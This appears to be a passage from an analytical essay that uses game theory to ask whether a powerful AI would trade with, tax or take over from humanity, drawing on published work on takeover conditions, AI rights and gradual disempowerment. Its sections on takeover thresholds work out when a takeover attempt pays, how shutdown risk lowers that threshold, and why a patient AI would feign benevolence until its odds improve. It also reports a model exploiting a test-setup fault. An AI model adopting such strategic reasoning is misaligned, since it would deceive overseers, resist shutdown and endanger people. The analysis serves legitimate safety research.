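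A victim who understands the extortioner's strategy can also see that the extortioner might change it. The game then resembles an ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to divide a sum and both get nothing if the other rejects the proposal. The victim can defect in every round until the terms improve. Against a multiple of 3, the victim loses about 0.91 a round by doing this, and the extortioner loses about 2.73. If the victim expects to win fair cooperation, holding out is worthwhile for up to seven rounds at a discount factor of 0.9 and up to 78 at 0.99.

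Refusal fails if the extortioner will not or cannot respond. She may have fixed her strategy and, in Press and Dyson's phrase, "gone to lunch". *Evolutionary Extortion and Mischief* suggests that two players who both understand the game might settle on a fair division, or might keep refusing each other's terms and both do badly. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* lists the ability to make credible commitments among the things machine intelligence may change. An AI that could prove its strategy was fixed would have a considerable advantage in this game.

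The victim of extortion can also commit to a strategy. *Outlearning extortioners* (Chen and Fu, 2023) identifies "unbending" strategies, against which an extortioner gets the highest payoff by becoming fair. *Steering control of payoff-maximizing players in adaptive learning dynamics* (Chen and Fu, 2023) explains that generous zero-determinant strategies are one class of unbending strategies.

*Zero-Determinant Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Shulman, 2012) gives a recipe for a generous strategy. The player cooperates whenever the other side has just cooperated, with probability 1/8 after being exploited, and with probability 1/4 after mutual defection. If the scores fall below 3, the generous player's shortfall is then twice the opponent's. Against this strategy, an extortioner with a multiple of 3 averages 2.2, and the generous player averages 1.4. The extortioner would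 get 2.33 by lowering the multiple to 2, and nearly 3 by lowering it to 1, which is fair. By not yielding, the generous player gives up about half a point per round for as long as the extortioner holds out.

Shulman also disputes that extortion is generally the better way to play. In a tournament among about twenty strategies, an extortionate one with a multiple of 2 outscored its opponent in more matches than any other strategy except constant defection, but came second to last in total points. Extortion works best against a single opponent who adapts. This is somewhat reassuring if AI systems have to deal with many parties, including each other, since two extortioners who meet both end up with 1, but less so if one AI faces humanity alone.

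How well refusal works also depends on each side's floor, the payoff it gets without cooperation. Suppose an AI trades in half the rounds, so that humans average 1.5 a round and the AI averages 4. If both floors are 1, humans lose 0.5 a round by refusing and the AI loses 3. If the human floor falls to 0 and the AI's rises to 3, humans lose 1.5 and the AI loses only 1. If the AI's floor reaches 4, it loses nothing, so refusal puts no pressure on it, however firm humans are.

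### Fairness norms and focal points

Humans might still do much better than their guaranteed minimum if both sides expected to share the gains fairly. The economist Thomas Schelling showed that people often coordinate by choosing a solution that stands out, which he called a focal point. According to the Nobel Prize's *Popular information* on his work, he studied this ability in situations without any strong conflict of interest. Dividing a surplus involves a sharper conflict, but the parties still share an interest in avoiding a breakdown.

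In a symmetric prisoner's dilemma, equal scores are an obvious focal point. The payoffs of 3 and 3 in the Work/Trade game look like an equally obvious one only because of how they are written. Human welfare and an AI's goals have no common unit, so multiplying all the AI's payoffs by a thousand would turn the "equal trade" into 3 and 3,000 without changing the AI's choices.

One way round this is to judge fairness by each side's gains relative to its own prospects, as *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games* (2025) does for games in which the players have different costs and benefits. It calls a strategy fair if the strategy keeps the payoffs on the line between mutual defection and mutual cooperation, even if the scores are unequal. In the original Work/Trade game, this line runs from (1, 1) to (3, 3). But at x = 4 with a human floor of 0, it runs from (0, 4) to (3, 3), so every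 step towards cooperation makes the AI worse off.

The best-known rule for dividing a surplus, proposed by John Nash in 1950, has a similar weakness. Under this rule, bargainers choose the outcome that maximises the product of their gains over what each would get without a deal. With both floors at 1, the result is equal trade. With the human floor at 0, humans get 2.25 at x = 2 and 0.75 at x = 4. An AI could follow Nash's rule exactly and still give humans less as it grew stronger, because the rule takes each side's bargaining position as given.

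A norm that ignored power would protect humans better, but it would need support, and people's dislike of unfair treatment might provide some. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, report that people refused to cooperate fully with extortioners even though it cost them money. An AI that expected humans to react this way could do better by offering decent terms from the start, whether or not it cared about fairness. This incentive would weaken as the AI's losses from human refusal shrank.

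Press suggested a more formal arrangement in *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (Press and Dyson, 2012). A zero-determinant strategy can also set the other player's long-run score anywhere from 1 to 3. Two players who know this could sign a treaty in which each sets the other's score at 3 and lowers it by an agreed amount after a violation. Neither could gain by cheating, because neither controls its own score.

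The Work/Trade game allows only half of this treaty. By varying how often they work, humans can fix the AI's average anywhere between x and 3, a range that shrinks to nothing as x approaches 3. The AI cannot fix the human average above 1.

Norms, focal points and treaties can help the two sides settle on one of several equilibria, but they can't create equilibria that the payoffs rule out. At x = 4, if the AI cared only about the payoffs in the table, no shared idea of fairness could raise humans' average payoff to 1.5. An AI that valued fairness for its own sake might give humans more, but its restraint would then come from its values, and the argument for cooperation was supposed to work without relying on those.

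## Whether an AI able to win outright still faces a repeated game

The threat of punishment works only if the injured player can respond in the next round. Humans could respond to an AI that took goods without paying, but not to one that had successfully taken over, because they would be dead or would have lost control of their armies, factories and computers.

### Moves that nobody can undo

Game theorists study changes of this kind with stochastic games, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. Each round begins in a state that determines the payoffs from the players' moves, and those moves affect the next state. In an arms race, for example, the state could be the size of each side's arsenal. An ordinary repeated game has only one state. An absorbing state is one that play can never leave, such as one in which a player has been destroyed.

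Folk theorems hold for some stochastic games. Dutta (1995), in *A Folk Theorem for Stochastic Games*, proved one that covers many of the models economists use. Fudenberg and Yamamoto (2009), in *The Folk Theorem for Irreducible Stochastic Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring*, extended it to players who see only imperfect signals of each other's moves. Both results require the game to be irreducible, meaning that no single player can permanently close off any state. Whatever that player does, the others can act so that the game has some chance of moving from any state to any other. Fudenberg and Yamamoto give the example of competing firms whose know-how grows with each sale and fades through "organizational forgetting", so a firm that is ahead today can fall behind later.

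In an irreducible game, very patient players hardly care which state they are in, because play can keep returning to every state. The payoffs they can reach and the minimum each can guarantee are then almost the same from every starting state. As *Equilibrium Payoffs in Stochastic Games with Gradual State Changes* explains, the stochastic folk theorems depend on this independence. Without it, a single move could permanently change what the players can offer or threaten.

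Suppose a game has two states, shared control and AI control, and a takeover moves it permanently from the first to the second. Under AI control, the AI gets 5 and humans get 0 in every round, whatever humans do, so a human threat to defect forever can influence the AI only under shared control. Fudenberg and Yamamoto point out that any one-shot game can be written as the first round of a stochastic game that then enters an absorbing state, which it never leaves. Players in a game that goes on forever may therefore have no more reason to cooperate than if they met only once.

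The theorem holds if the game is irreducible, but cooperation can sometimes last in games that are not. When a takeover is possible, whether cooperation lasts depends on what each side stands to gain and lose.

### The takeover condition

Suppose an AI gets c in every round from cooperating. If it attempts a takeover, it succeeds with probability p and gets g in every round from then on. If it fails, it gets f in every round. The attempt is worth more than cooperation when

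[pg + (1 − p)f]/(1 − δ) > c/(1 − δ).

Both sides contain the same factor, so the discount factor cancels and leaves

pg + (1 − p)f > c, or p > (c − f)/(g − f).

How patient the AI is makes no difference here, because the results of a takeover attempt, whether it succeeds or fails, last as long as the cooperation they replace. After a successful takeover, there are no later rounds in which humans could punish the AI, as they could after an ordinary breach.

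With c = 3, g = 5 and f = 0, the AI needs a chance of success above 0.6. If victory is worth 1,000 a round instead of 5, it needs a chance above only 0.003. Harsher punishment for failure does little to offset such a large prize. If humans could make failure worth −7, the threshold would rise from 0.6 to about 0.83 when g is 5, but only from 0.003 to about 0.01 when g is 1,000. To raise the threshold to 0.6 when g is 1,000, they would have to make failure worth about −1,500.

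The discount factor cancels only if the AI is as likely to survive under cooperation as after a victory, an assumption that may be too generous to cooperation. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that under present law AI companies have strong reasons to switch off or reprogram a misaligned system, and that a capable system would expect this. Suppose a cooperating AI faces a 10 percent chance of shutdown after each round, while a victorious one faces none. With a discount factor of 0.99 before the risk of shutdown, c = 3, g = 5 and f = 0, the threshold falls from 0.6 to about 0.055. Shutdown is also an absorbing state, and humans who keep the option of using it make cooperation less valuable to the AI.

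### Why patience can favour conflict

Fighting usually has a price even for the winner. Suppose a takeover attempt has a one-time cost K, whether it succeeds or fails. The AI then prefers the attempt when

pg + (1 − p)f − (1 − δ)K > c.

The factor (1 − δ) spreads K over all later rounds, so K matters less to a more patient AI. The table uses K = 20, with c = 3, g = 5 and f = 0 as before.

| Discount factor | Cost of conflict, spread over all rounds | Chance of success needed |
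|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 0.64 |
| 0.999 | 0.02 | 0.604 |

At δ = 0.9, even an AI certain of victory would only break even by attacking. At δ = 0.99, it would attack with a two-in-three chance of winning. Patience therefore makes attack more attractive here, whereas it usually supports cooperation in repeated games. A long war has the same effect as a destructive one. If the AI got nothing during ten rounds of fighting, it would never attack at δ = 0.9, but at δ = 0.99 it would need only about a 66 percent chance of winning.

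If a war destroyed something the AI could never replace, the loss would lower g, and patience would not shrink that loss as it would a temporary one. Humans are therefore safer if an attack would permanently ruin what the AI wants than if it would only set the AI back a few years.

Economists have found the same reversal in models of conflict between people. Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996), in *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?*, showed that placing more weight on the future can make cooperation harder. In Garfinkel and Skaperdas's *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information* (2000), a peaceful settlement means sharing what is available today and giving up the chance of a permanent advantage, so war becomes more likely as the future becomes more important.

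*Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2009) reports a test of a version of this with students at the University of California, Los Angeles. Pairs competed for a prize of 100 points a round, and each player paid 30 points a round to stay armed. If both settled, they split the prize and kept paying to arm. If either chose to fight, the conflict destroyed 30 points, and the computer picked a winner at random. The winner took the whole prize in every later round and no longer paid to arm, while the loser got nothing. Each player chose only once, knowing the chance that the game would continue after each round.

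| Chance of another round | Expected points from settling | Expected points from fighting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 55 |
| 0.75 | 80 | 155 |

Players chose to fight significantly more often when the chance of another round was 0.5 or 0.75 than when it was zero. The overall difference between 0.5 and 0.75 was small. The experiment shows that people respond to this incentive when someone explains it to them. Players could not build trust over several rounds, and doing so might have changed their choices.

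Much of the gain from fighting in this game comes from the winner no longer having to stay armed. Similarly, an AI that spent effort on satisfying or evading its overseers would save that effort by winning.

Wiseman (2016), in *When Does Predation Dominate Collusion?*, proved a stronger result about firms that can drive each other into bankruptcy. Each firm's financial strength rises and falls at random, and a stronger firm is more likely to survive a price war. Suppose two firms could share profits of 10 a round, and a monopolist would also earn 10. If a firm at its strongest has a 70 percent chance of winning a price war, a patient firm can wait for that moment, attack, and expect about 7 a round. The other firm can do the same, but they can't both get 7 out of 10. Wiseman showed that under conditions like these, very patient firms start a price war almost at once in every Nash equilibrium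 and fight until at most one is left. In a price war in the 1820s, Cornelius Vanderbilt's steamboat line cut its fare between New Jersey and Manhattan to zero and gave passengers a free dinner, and the rival line collapsed.

Wiseman's condition for war is close to the takeover condition with f = 0, since it compares the chance of winning multiplied by the prize with the share from cooperation. It also implies that peace is safe between two firms that sell to different halves of a market and together earn twice what either could earn alone. Neither gains by destroying the other, however good its chances. The same would be true of an AI that earned as much from cooperating with humans as it could by ruling without them.

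The possibility of new competitors can also give established firms a reason to keep each other in business, since a newcomer might risk a price war against one surviving firm but not against several. Similarly, an AI that defeated humanity might still have to face powerful agents it had not yet met.

### Waiting for better odds

An AI whose chances of a successful takeover are improving may do best to keep cooperating even after an attack has become worthwhile. Suppose its chance of success is 0.65, and a new data centre opening in ten rounds will raise it to 0.95. With c = 3, g = 5, f = 0 and no cost of conflict, attacking now is worth an average of 3.25 a round. Waiting for the data centre is worth about 4.58 if δ = 0.99 but only about 3.19 if δ = 0.8, so a patient AI waits, while an impatient one attacks at once.

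If the chance of success rises gradually, a patient AI will wait until that chance has almost stopped rising, so its attack will come later and be more likely to succeed than a less patient AI's. At δ = 0.99, an AI with a 90 percent chance of success would wait another round if that raised the chance by more than about 0.3 percentage points. At δ = 0.9, it would wait only for an increase of more than about 3.3 points.

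Until then, the AI would behave just like one that intended to cooperate forever. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) warned that unsafe systems might "actively mimic safe benevolence until they became powerful", because humans would destroy a system that showed its aims too early.

A good record is weak evidence that an AI will keep behaving well. Suppose people think there is a 20 percent chance that an AI is waiting for an opportunity to win and an 80 percent chance that it will always cooperate. If both kinds of AI would have behaved perfectly so far, even a thousand rounds of perfect behaviour leave the estimate at 20 percent. If half of the waiting AIs would have misbehaved by now, a perfect record lowers the estimate to about 11 percent. Good behaviour would be much more informative if the AI had believed it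 could win and still held back, but few people would want to test this by giving an AI a real opportunity to win.

An AI already above the threshold has less reason to wait when its odds of winning are about to get worse. If humans were about to install better safeguards, or a rival AI was about to appear, it would do best to attack immediately. Wiseman's firms likewise fight early because the stronger one expects to lose its lead.

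### Uncertain victory and modest goals

The takeover condition also offers reassurance about AI systems that might lose. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that systems with many different goals would seek resources and protect themselves, which could bring them into conflict with people. Carl Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, replied that this threat is smaller for systems that could plausibly defeat humanity but not be confident of it. They are less likely to succeed if they attack, which also gives them less motive to attack. An AI with a 30 percent chance of success is dangerous if it attacks, but with c = 3, g = 5 and f = 0, it does better not to.

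In Shulman's account, the likelihood of aggression depends on how the AI values cooperation compared with victory and defeat. If defeat is worth 0 and victory is worth 1, aggression is worthwhile for the AI only when p, its chance of success, exceeds the value of cooperation. The AI therefore needs more than a 95 percent chance if cooperation is worth 95 percent as much as victory, but only slightly more than a one-in-a-million chance if cooperation is worth a millionth as much.

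Shulman therefore suggests that if people cannot make AI systems reliably safe, they might still reduce the risk by building systems whose demands for resources are easy to satisfy. An AI that wanted to keep one telescope running could get nearly everything it wanted from a friendly government, whereas one that wanted as many telescopes as possible would always have something to gain from more territory. Shulman also suggests that humans credibly commit to narrowing the gap between what a potentially threatening system would get from cooperating and what it would get from winning.

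Even modest goals don't guarantee that an AI will cooperate. If the AI thought there was a 10 percent chance that humans would someday dismantle its telescope, cooperation would be worth only 0.9 to it, and a takeover with a 95 percent chance of success would be the safer choice. Humans could satisfy such an AI with few resources, but they would also have to be reliable. Its developers would need enough control over its goals to make them modest. This is less demanding than teaching an AI to care about people, but it means abandoning the claim that cooperation is in an AI's interest whatever its goals are.

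### How far away the limit is

Salib and Goldstein divide AI systems into three levels of power. Humans can reliably control a low-power system, however much its goals conflict with theirs. A high-power system could reliably overpower humanity. Moderate-power systems cover the wide range in between, and they have some chance of escaping or defeating human control but would take a serious risk by trying. Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems rights to own property, make contracts and sue, so that moderate-power systems gain more from trade than from conflict.

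They concede that this would not restrain an AI that could win with trivial losses and had nothing to gain from trade: "at the limit of AI power, no human-AI cooperation is possible". But they argue that the limit is remote. To ignore the losses from war, an AI would need weapons that took few resources to make and were devastating to people but harmless to everything it wanted to keep. They would also have to work too fast for humans to respond, even by destroying their own resources out of spite. To ignore the benefits of trade, the AI would need so much time, energy and computing power that it had no use for human help, even with its less important tasks.

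They give the example of a war that destroys 20 percent of all resources and that each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can then expect 40 percent of the original total from war, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gave them more. If the AI's chance of winning rises to 90 percent, it can expect 72 percent from war and humans can expect 8 percent. Peaceful divisions that both prefer still exist, but they leave humans with at most 28 percent. If the AI were certain to win, humans could keep no more than the 20 percent that a war would have destroyed.

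This is a good reason to expect restraint from an AI that could easily lose, or whose victory would ruin much of what it wanted. It is weaker as an argument that takeover becomes attractive only when victory is certain and involves no losses. Salib and Goldstein themselves compare the expected value of defeating humans with that of continued cooperation, and the first can exceed the second long before victory reaches that point. In their example, an AI that received half of all resources in peacetime would prefer war only if its chance of winning were above 62.5 percent. For an AI that received a tenth, the threshold would be only 12.5 percent, so it could prefer war while still far from the high-power level.

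The other weakness is that AI might reach the limit soon, even if that requires much greater capability. Yudkowsky and colleagues argue that an AI that matched humans at research might improve itself far beyond human level before policymakers could respond, particularly if there was enough spare hardware to run many fast copies of it. They acknowledge that diminishing returns could slow this down, in which case the moderate-power stage might last long enough for people to strengthen their defences. But the incentives that depend on war being costly might hold only briefly if progress was sudden.

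Salib and Goldstein also consider a moderate-power AI that uses its rights to gather resources, becomes a high-power system and then attacks. Humans might have defeated the original system but could not defeat the later one. They reply that without rights the conflict would have come immediately, and they propose legal duties to stop AI systems from building up power, as well as investment in human defences. These measures might keep p low, but an AI that expected to outgrow them would have strong reason to comply until it did.

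A commenter on the post *But why would the AI kill us?* estimates that even a moderately advanced civilisation could protect itself from humanity with less than a trillionth of its resources. The commenter thinks a weak AI might find killing most people the easiest way to win, but a very powerful one would gain almost nothing by it. A takeover would therefore not have to mean extinction. Once humans could no longer threaten the AI, leaving them alive would take few of its resources, so even a slight preference for their survival could be enough for it to spare them.

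## What an AI could gain from humans by trade or taxation

An AI with no preference for human survival might still keep people alive if it profited from them. It could buy their goods and labour, or tax what they produced. How well people fared would depend on what their work was worth to the AI, and on what it could do with their land and energy if they were gone.

### Trade as a reason not to attack

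Salib and Goldstein start from an all-out confrontation in which each side can attack or ignore the other. Humans attack by shutting down, reprogramming or completely controlling the AI, and the AI attacks by permanently stopping humans from pursuing their own goals. Human payoffs are listed first.

| | AI attacks | AI ignores humans |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| Humans ignore the AI | 0, 5000 | 3000, 3000 |

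The payoffs are those of the usual prisoner's dilemma multiplied by a thousand, so both sides attack. Legal penalties would not deter the AI, because it already expects its owners to shut it down.

A legal right not to be deleted might help, but only for some payoffs. Suppose this right obliges humans who exploit an obedient AI to leave it 1,500 of the 5,000 they would otherwise take. The AI then gets 1,500 by obeying and 1,000 by fighting, while humans keep 3,500, more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. But if exploiting the AI were worth only 3,999, no transfer would work, because the AI would need more than 1,000 to obey and humans would then keep less than 3,000. Humans would also lose whatever the right gives the AI, so they would be tempted to withdraw it.

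Salib and Goldstein favour giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue, because trade can make both sides better off. An AI might supply a vaccine in return for computing time. Without courts, this exchange is a prisoner's dilemma, because each side gains by taking what the other provides and giving nothing in return. Each side gets 3 if both keep the bargain and 1 if neither does, while a side that cheats alone gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. If a court makes the cheat pay damages, a one-sided breach leaves both with 2, so each does better by keeping the bargain. Property rights let the AI keep the computing time it has earned, and the right to sue stops people from threatening to destroy the AI unless it accepts bad terms.

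No court could enforce an agreement not to go to war, since the winner might destroy the court. The proposal therefore relies on a long series of small deals, which can continue until one side attacks. After 1,667 deals worth 3 to each side, each has earned 5,001, slightly more than the 5,000 it would get by attacking a peaceful partner.

| | AI attacks | AI trades |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
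| Humans trade | 0, 5000 | more than 5000 each |

Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Mutual cooperation is best for both sides, but each would rather attack than trade with an attacker, so peace and war are both equilibria. The more trade is worth to the AI, the less it needs to trust humans. If peaceful trade is worth 10,000 to the AI, it will trade if it sees at least a one-in-six chance that humans will too. At 6,000 it needs an even chance, and at 5,001 it needs to be 99.9 percent sure. Salib and Goldstein suggest granting the rights early, while AI systems are still weak. This would be a believable sign of peaceful intentions because humans would be giving up the chance to exploit them.

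Although the deals are repeated, the argument is closer to a one-shot game with the value of trade added than to the folk theorems. In those theorems, players cooperate because others would punish a breach in later rounds. Here courts punish breaches of contract, and a successful attack goes unpunished. Repetition matters only because it increases the total gains an attacker would forgo. If an AI could ignore the courts but not win a war, each small deal would become a prisoner's dilemma again, and both sides would need trigger strategies to keep trading.

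Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say in a note that including it would generally just require more rounds. That is true only if the players are very patient. With a discount factor of 0.99 per deal, even trade that continues forever is worth only 3/(1 − 0.99) = 300. For it to be worth more than 5,000, the discount factor has to be above 0.9994. If the two sides made one deal a day, that would mean valuing next year's payoffs at about 80 percent of today's, which is not especially patient, but with one deal a year it would take extraordinary patience. Frequent, large-scale trade would therefore restrain an AI much better than an occasional exchange.

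The model also fixes an attacker's total at 5,000, regardless of how much it has already earned from trade. In the three-round example in the article's appendix, each round of trade is worth 4, and attacking a peaceful partner leaves the attacker with 10 in all. An AI that had earned 8 from two rounds would finish with 12 by trading again and with 10 by attacking. But if it could keep its earlier earnings, it would finish with 18 by attacking. Both sides would then attack in the last round and, foreseeing this, in the first. If an AI would keep its past earnings after attacking, its restraint depends on the trade still to come.

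The calculation also assumes that the winner earns nothing after its victory. If an AI could instead earn 2 in every later round by using robots on captured land, trade would earn only 1 more per round than conquest and would take 5,000 rounds to overtake it. If the robots earned 3 per round, trade would never catch up.

Salib and Goldstein cite evidence from human conflicts that trade may give people a stake in peace. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less interfaith conflict today, and in a randomised trial, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But the groups in these studies had similar abilities and needs, and an AI might share neither with its trading partners.

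### Flight, taxation and credit

Thompson also asks what might restrain his zinc-seeking AI if it were too strong for humans to punish.

Suppose first that several equally strong AI systems each control a territory. If the local AI takes everything, people move some of their productive capacity to a rival's territory, and the local AI collects less from then on. If it is patient enough, it will take a smaller share, leaving people enough to make staying worthwhile. Thompson calls this a "market for theft". People would live as if under competing governments that taxed them and gave nothing in return.

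The option to leave protects people only if a rival AI would take less from them. Thompson suggests that a rival might need less zinc or be more benevolent. If every AI were equally greedy, or if the AIs agreed not to compete for people, the option would be worth nothing. Even with such a rival, it would be worth little to people who couldn't move their farms or mines.

Thompson next supposes that a single AI rules everyone and nobody can leave. He draws on the economist Mancur Olson's idea that a ruler with a secure monopoly over a population's output has an "encompassing interest" in keeping that output high. If the ruler takes everything today, people will have less reason to produce tomorrow.

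Let S be what the AI gets in the first round by taking everything, s what it gets in each later round after people have cut back, and T what it gets in every round from a tax that keeps them producing. Taxing is at least as good for the AI when

T/(1 − δ) ≥ S + δs/(1 − δ).

Rearranged in the same way as the grim trigger condition, this becomes

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

The left-hand side is the discounted fall in what the AI can steal next round. The right-hand side is what it gains now by stealing instead of taxing. With S = 10, T = 6 and s = 2, the condition is 8δ ≥ 4, so the AI does at least as well by taxing if its discount factor δ is at least 0.5. At δ = 0.9, taxing is worth 60 and stealing 28. At δ = 0.2, taxing is worth 7.5 and stealing 10.5.

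Unlike a grim trigger, this restraint doesn't depend on anyone carrying out a threat. People produce less after a theft because they have less reason to work, or because the AI has taken their tools. A digital system that could run indefinitely might easily be patient enough to hold back, as Thompson argues, though one that expected to be replaced soon might not be.

If 10 is everything people make, the tax leaves them 4. That might support a decent life, but the AI has no reason to leave them more than they need to stay productive. If new technology doubled their output to 20 and they would still work for 4, the AI would take 16. It would gain nothing from supporting the old or the sick unless others worked harder for their sake. Thompson suggests that the AI might limit its own power, for example by fixing a tax schedule, because people who expected to keep their earnings would produce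 more. People would then need a reason to believe the AI would stick to the schedule.

He also considers slavery and concludes that a patient owner would provide food, healthcare and education where these raised output, and would avoid cruelty that lowered it. By the same reasoning, the owner would be cruel wherever cruelty raised output. If the AI could force people to keep producing after it had taken everything, s would no longer fall, and the AI would have no reason to tax moderately. With s at 6 or more in the example, stealing is better however patient the AI is.

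An encompassing interest also protects people only if it is nearly complete. Salib and Goldstein quote an account of the Portuguese Inquisition, which seized the assets of wealthy merchants of Jewish descent and used the money to find more victims. Foreign merchants became reluctant to deal with Portuguese ones. The Church controlled about a third of the country's economy, so it must have borne part of the loss, but others bore the rest. Several AI systems that drew on the same human population could likewise ruin it, each taking too much before the others did.

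In Thompson's last model, the AI has only one chance to take from humans and therefore no stake in their future output. If people produce a large surplus, the AI will steal it. They do better by producing only what they need and offering to make more if the AI pays in advance. Thompson adapts this from Peter Leeson's work on banditry in late precolonial west central Africa. The AI accepts if its discount factor for the delay before delivery is at least I/E, where I is what it gets by ignoring humans and E is what the zinc is worth to it after paying. If E is 5 and I is 3, the threshold is 0.6. If the AI can get 4.5 by ignoring humans, the threshold rises to 0.9, and at 5 or more it will not pay in advance.

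This strategy doesn't require people to organise a general strike. Anyone who produced a surplus on their own would lose it, so each person has enough reason not to produce one. But the payment must be something the AI can't take back, such as a medical discovery or a meal rather than a store of gold. Thompson describes people as worse off here than under taxation, yet if the AI pays, they get the full payoff from trade, which is the best outcome in the model. The bad outcome comes when the AI loses interest and leaves them to live at subsistence.

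Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if humans can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is impatient. But in the tax model, a patient AI has no better use for people's land and energy, so it can choose only between more and less profitable ways of exploiting people and can't replace them.

### Comparative advantage

Thompson expects human output to remain valuable because of comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour an AI can make 10 batteries or do 5 repairs, while a person can make 1 battery or do 2 repairs. In the time it takes each of them to do a repair, the AI could make 2 batteries, but the person could make only half a battery. If the AI trades 10 batteries for ten repairs, it gives up 10 batteries instead of the 20 it could have made in the time it would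 need to do the repairs itself. The person works five hours and gets 10 batteries instead of 5.

The gains can grow as the AI improves. If it learned to make 1,000 batteries an hour but still did only 5 repairs, each repair would mean giving up 200 batteries, so it could afford to pay people very well for repairs. Salib and Goldstein develop this point from an argument by the economist Noah Smith. They imagine an AI that wants only to discover prime numbers and hires people to maintain its servers, because doing the maintenance itself would take computing away from finding primes.

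However, the principle does not guarantee a living wage. Suppose the AI learned to do 10 repairs an hour and could still make 10 batteries an hour instead. Each repair would then take it as long as making 1 battery, so it would pay at most 2 batteries an hour to a person who does 2 repairs in that time. The person could make only 1 battery an hour alone, so both sides would still gain from any wage between 1 and 2 batteries. But if the person needed to earn 3 batteries an hour to pay for food and shelter, they could not live on that wage.

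The principle also assumes that both parties continue to exist. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2024) works through a similar example with two countries, then points out that comparative advantage did not save horses from the glue factory after cars arrived. The value of a horse's work could fall below the cost of its hay. Nor did comparative advantage ensure that Europeans would profit more from trading with Native Americans than from taking their land. In both cases, besides trading or not trading, the stronger party could use the weaker party's resources for something else.

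Suppose a plot of land feeds a worker whose labour is worth 4 a day to an AI, after all other costs. If solar panels on the same plot would be worth 5 a day, the AI gains by removing the worker, even though the labour is profitable. Secure property rights would help, because the AI would have to rent the land and the landowner could live on the rent. An AI strong enough to ignore property rights might take the land anyway, unless it feared that other powerful agents would then take its own property.

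Salib and Goldstein recognise this problem. They expect AI systems to copy themselves freely and so to run short of computer chips or energy rather than time. An AI short of chips could gain by hiring people, who don't need advanced chips to live. But people need energy, so an AI short of energy would have an incentive to seize the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". Salib and Goldstein reply that a more capable AI might solve its energy problem, perhaps by building fusion reactors, and then be short only of chips. That could happen, but the AI would presumably use more energy as it built more chips, so energy could become scarce again.

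One of the legal duties they propose would forbid AI systems from improving at tasks where people still outperform AI. They also hope that people will learn skills that complement AI. The ban would keep human labour valuable, but people would lose some of what AI could do for them. It would also be hardest to enforce against the systems that least need human labour.

Thompson's tax calculation changes if the AI can replace people. Suppose it gets 6 a round by taxing them, but would get 7 a round if it removed them and filled their land with machines. Taxing is then worth 6/(1 − δ) and replacement 7/(1 − δ), so replacement is better for every discount factor δ, however patient the AI is. A one-time loss from replacing people deters a patient AI less, as with the loss from a takeover attempt. If the loss is 20, taxing is worth 60 and replacement only 50 at δ = 0.9, so people survive. At δ =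 0.99, taxing is worth 600 and replacement 680, so the AI replaces them.

### A little sunlight

In his essay, Yudkowsky argues that having the rest of the solar system would not give a superintelligence a reason to leave Earth to humans. Earth receives about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light, so an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would give up only that fraction of its energy by leaving a gap for Earth. Yudkowsky compares this to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford it, but that gives him no reason to hand the money to a stranger.

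Offering an AI something in return for Earth's sunlight would not necessarily help. Arnault would pay $77 for a biscuit only if he valued it at $77 or more and could not get one for less elsewhere. Similarly, people would have to produce more from the sunlight, by the AI's standards, than the AI could.

Yudkowsky also argues against the hope that AI systems would be content with less. He says a company whose AI settled for one solar panel would regard it as a failure and build a different one. He adds that training a system to solve harder problems tends to make it persistent. He cites a security test in which OpenAI's o1 model found that its target had failed to start because of a fault in the test setup. The model used another fault to start the target and obtain the answer. This is evidence that training can produce persistence at a task, but much weaker evidence that a future system would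 want all the energy of the Sun.

The comparison with Arnault is also weak because he already owns the $77, whereas the AI would have to take Earth's sunlight from the people who live there. If trying to take it carried even a one-in-a-billion chance of losing everything, the expected loss would be about twice the value of the sunlight. An AI that had already enclosed the Sun might face no such risk. But it would probably have started on Earth, at a time when the planet's land, metals and power stations were nearly all the resources it could reach.

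Yudkowsky accepts that an AI that cared about people could preserve them using few resources. He estimates that human bodies use about 800 gigawatts of power in total, far less than the sunlight that reaches Earth. He disagrees with people who think the solar system is so large that humans would survive without such care.

### Losing leverage without a takeover

People could lose their economic value even if no AI plans to take over. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people. Labour has received about 60 percent of US national income for over a century, and consumers account for about 70 percent of spending. Governments need citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which has given rulers reason to educate them and grant them political rights.

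If AI systems did most of the work, these reasons would weaken. A government that drew its revenue mainly from taxes on AI companies would lose little if its citizens stopped working. It would still have a stake in production, through Olson's encompassing interest, but the producers would be machines. Companies that insisted on human workers would lose business to those that did not. People would also stop training for occupations they expected AI to take over, which would make them easier to replace.

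In the Work/Trade game, this amounts to a steady rise in x, the other side's payoff when humans withhold their work. The rise comes from thousands of separate decisions by employers and customers, none of which breaks an agreement. A trigger strategy does not protect people here, because they would retaliate only after a breach, and there is none. By the time they wanted to strike, a strike might do the other side very little harm.

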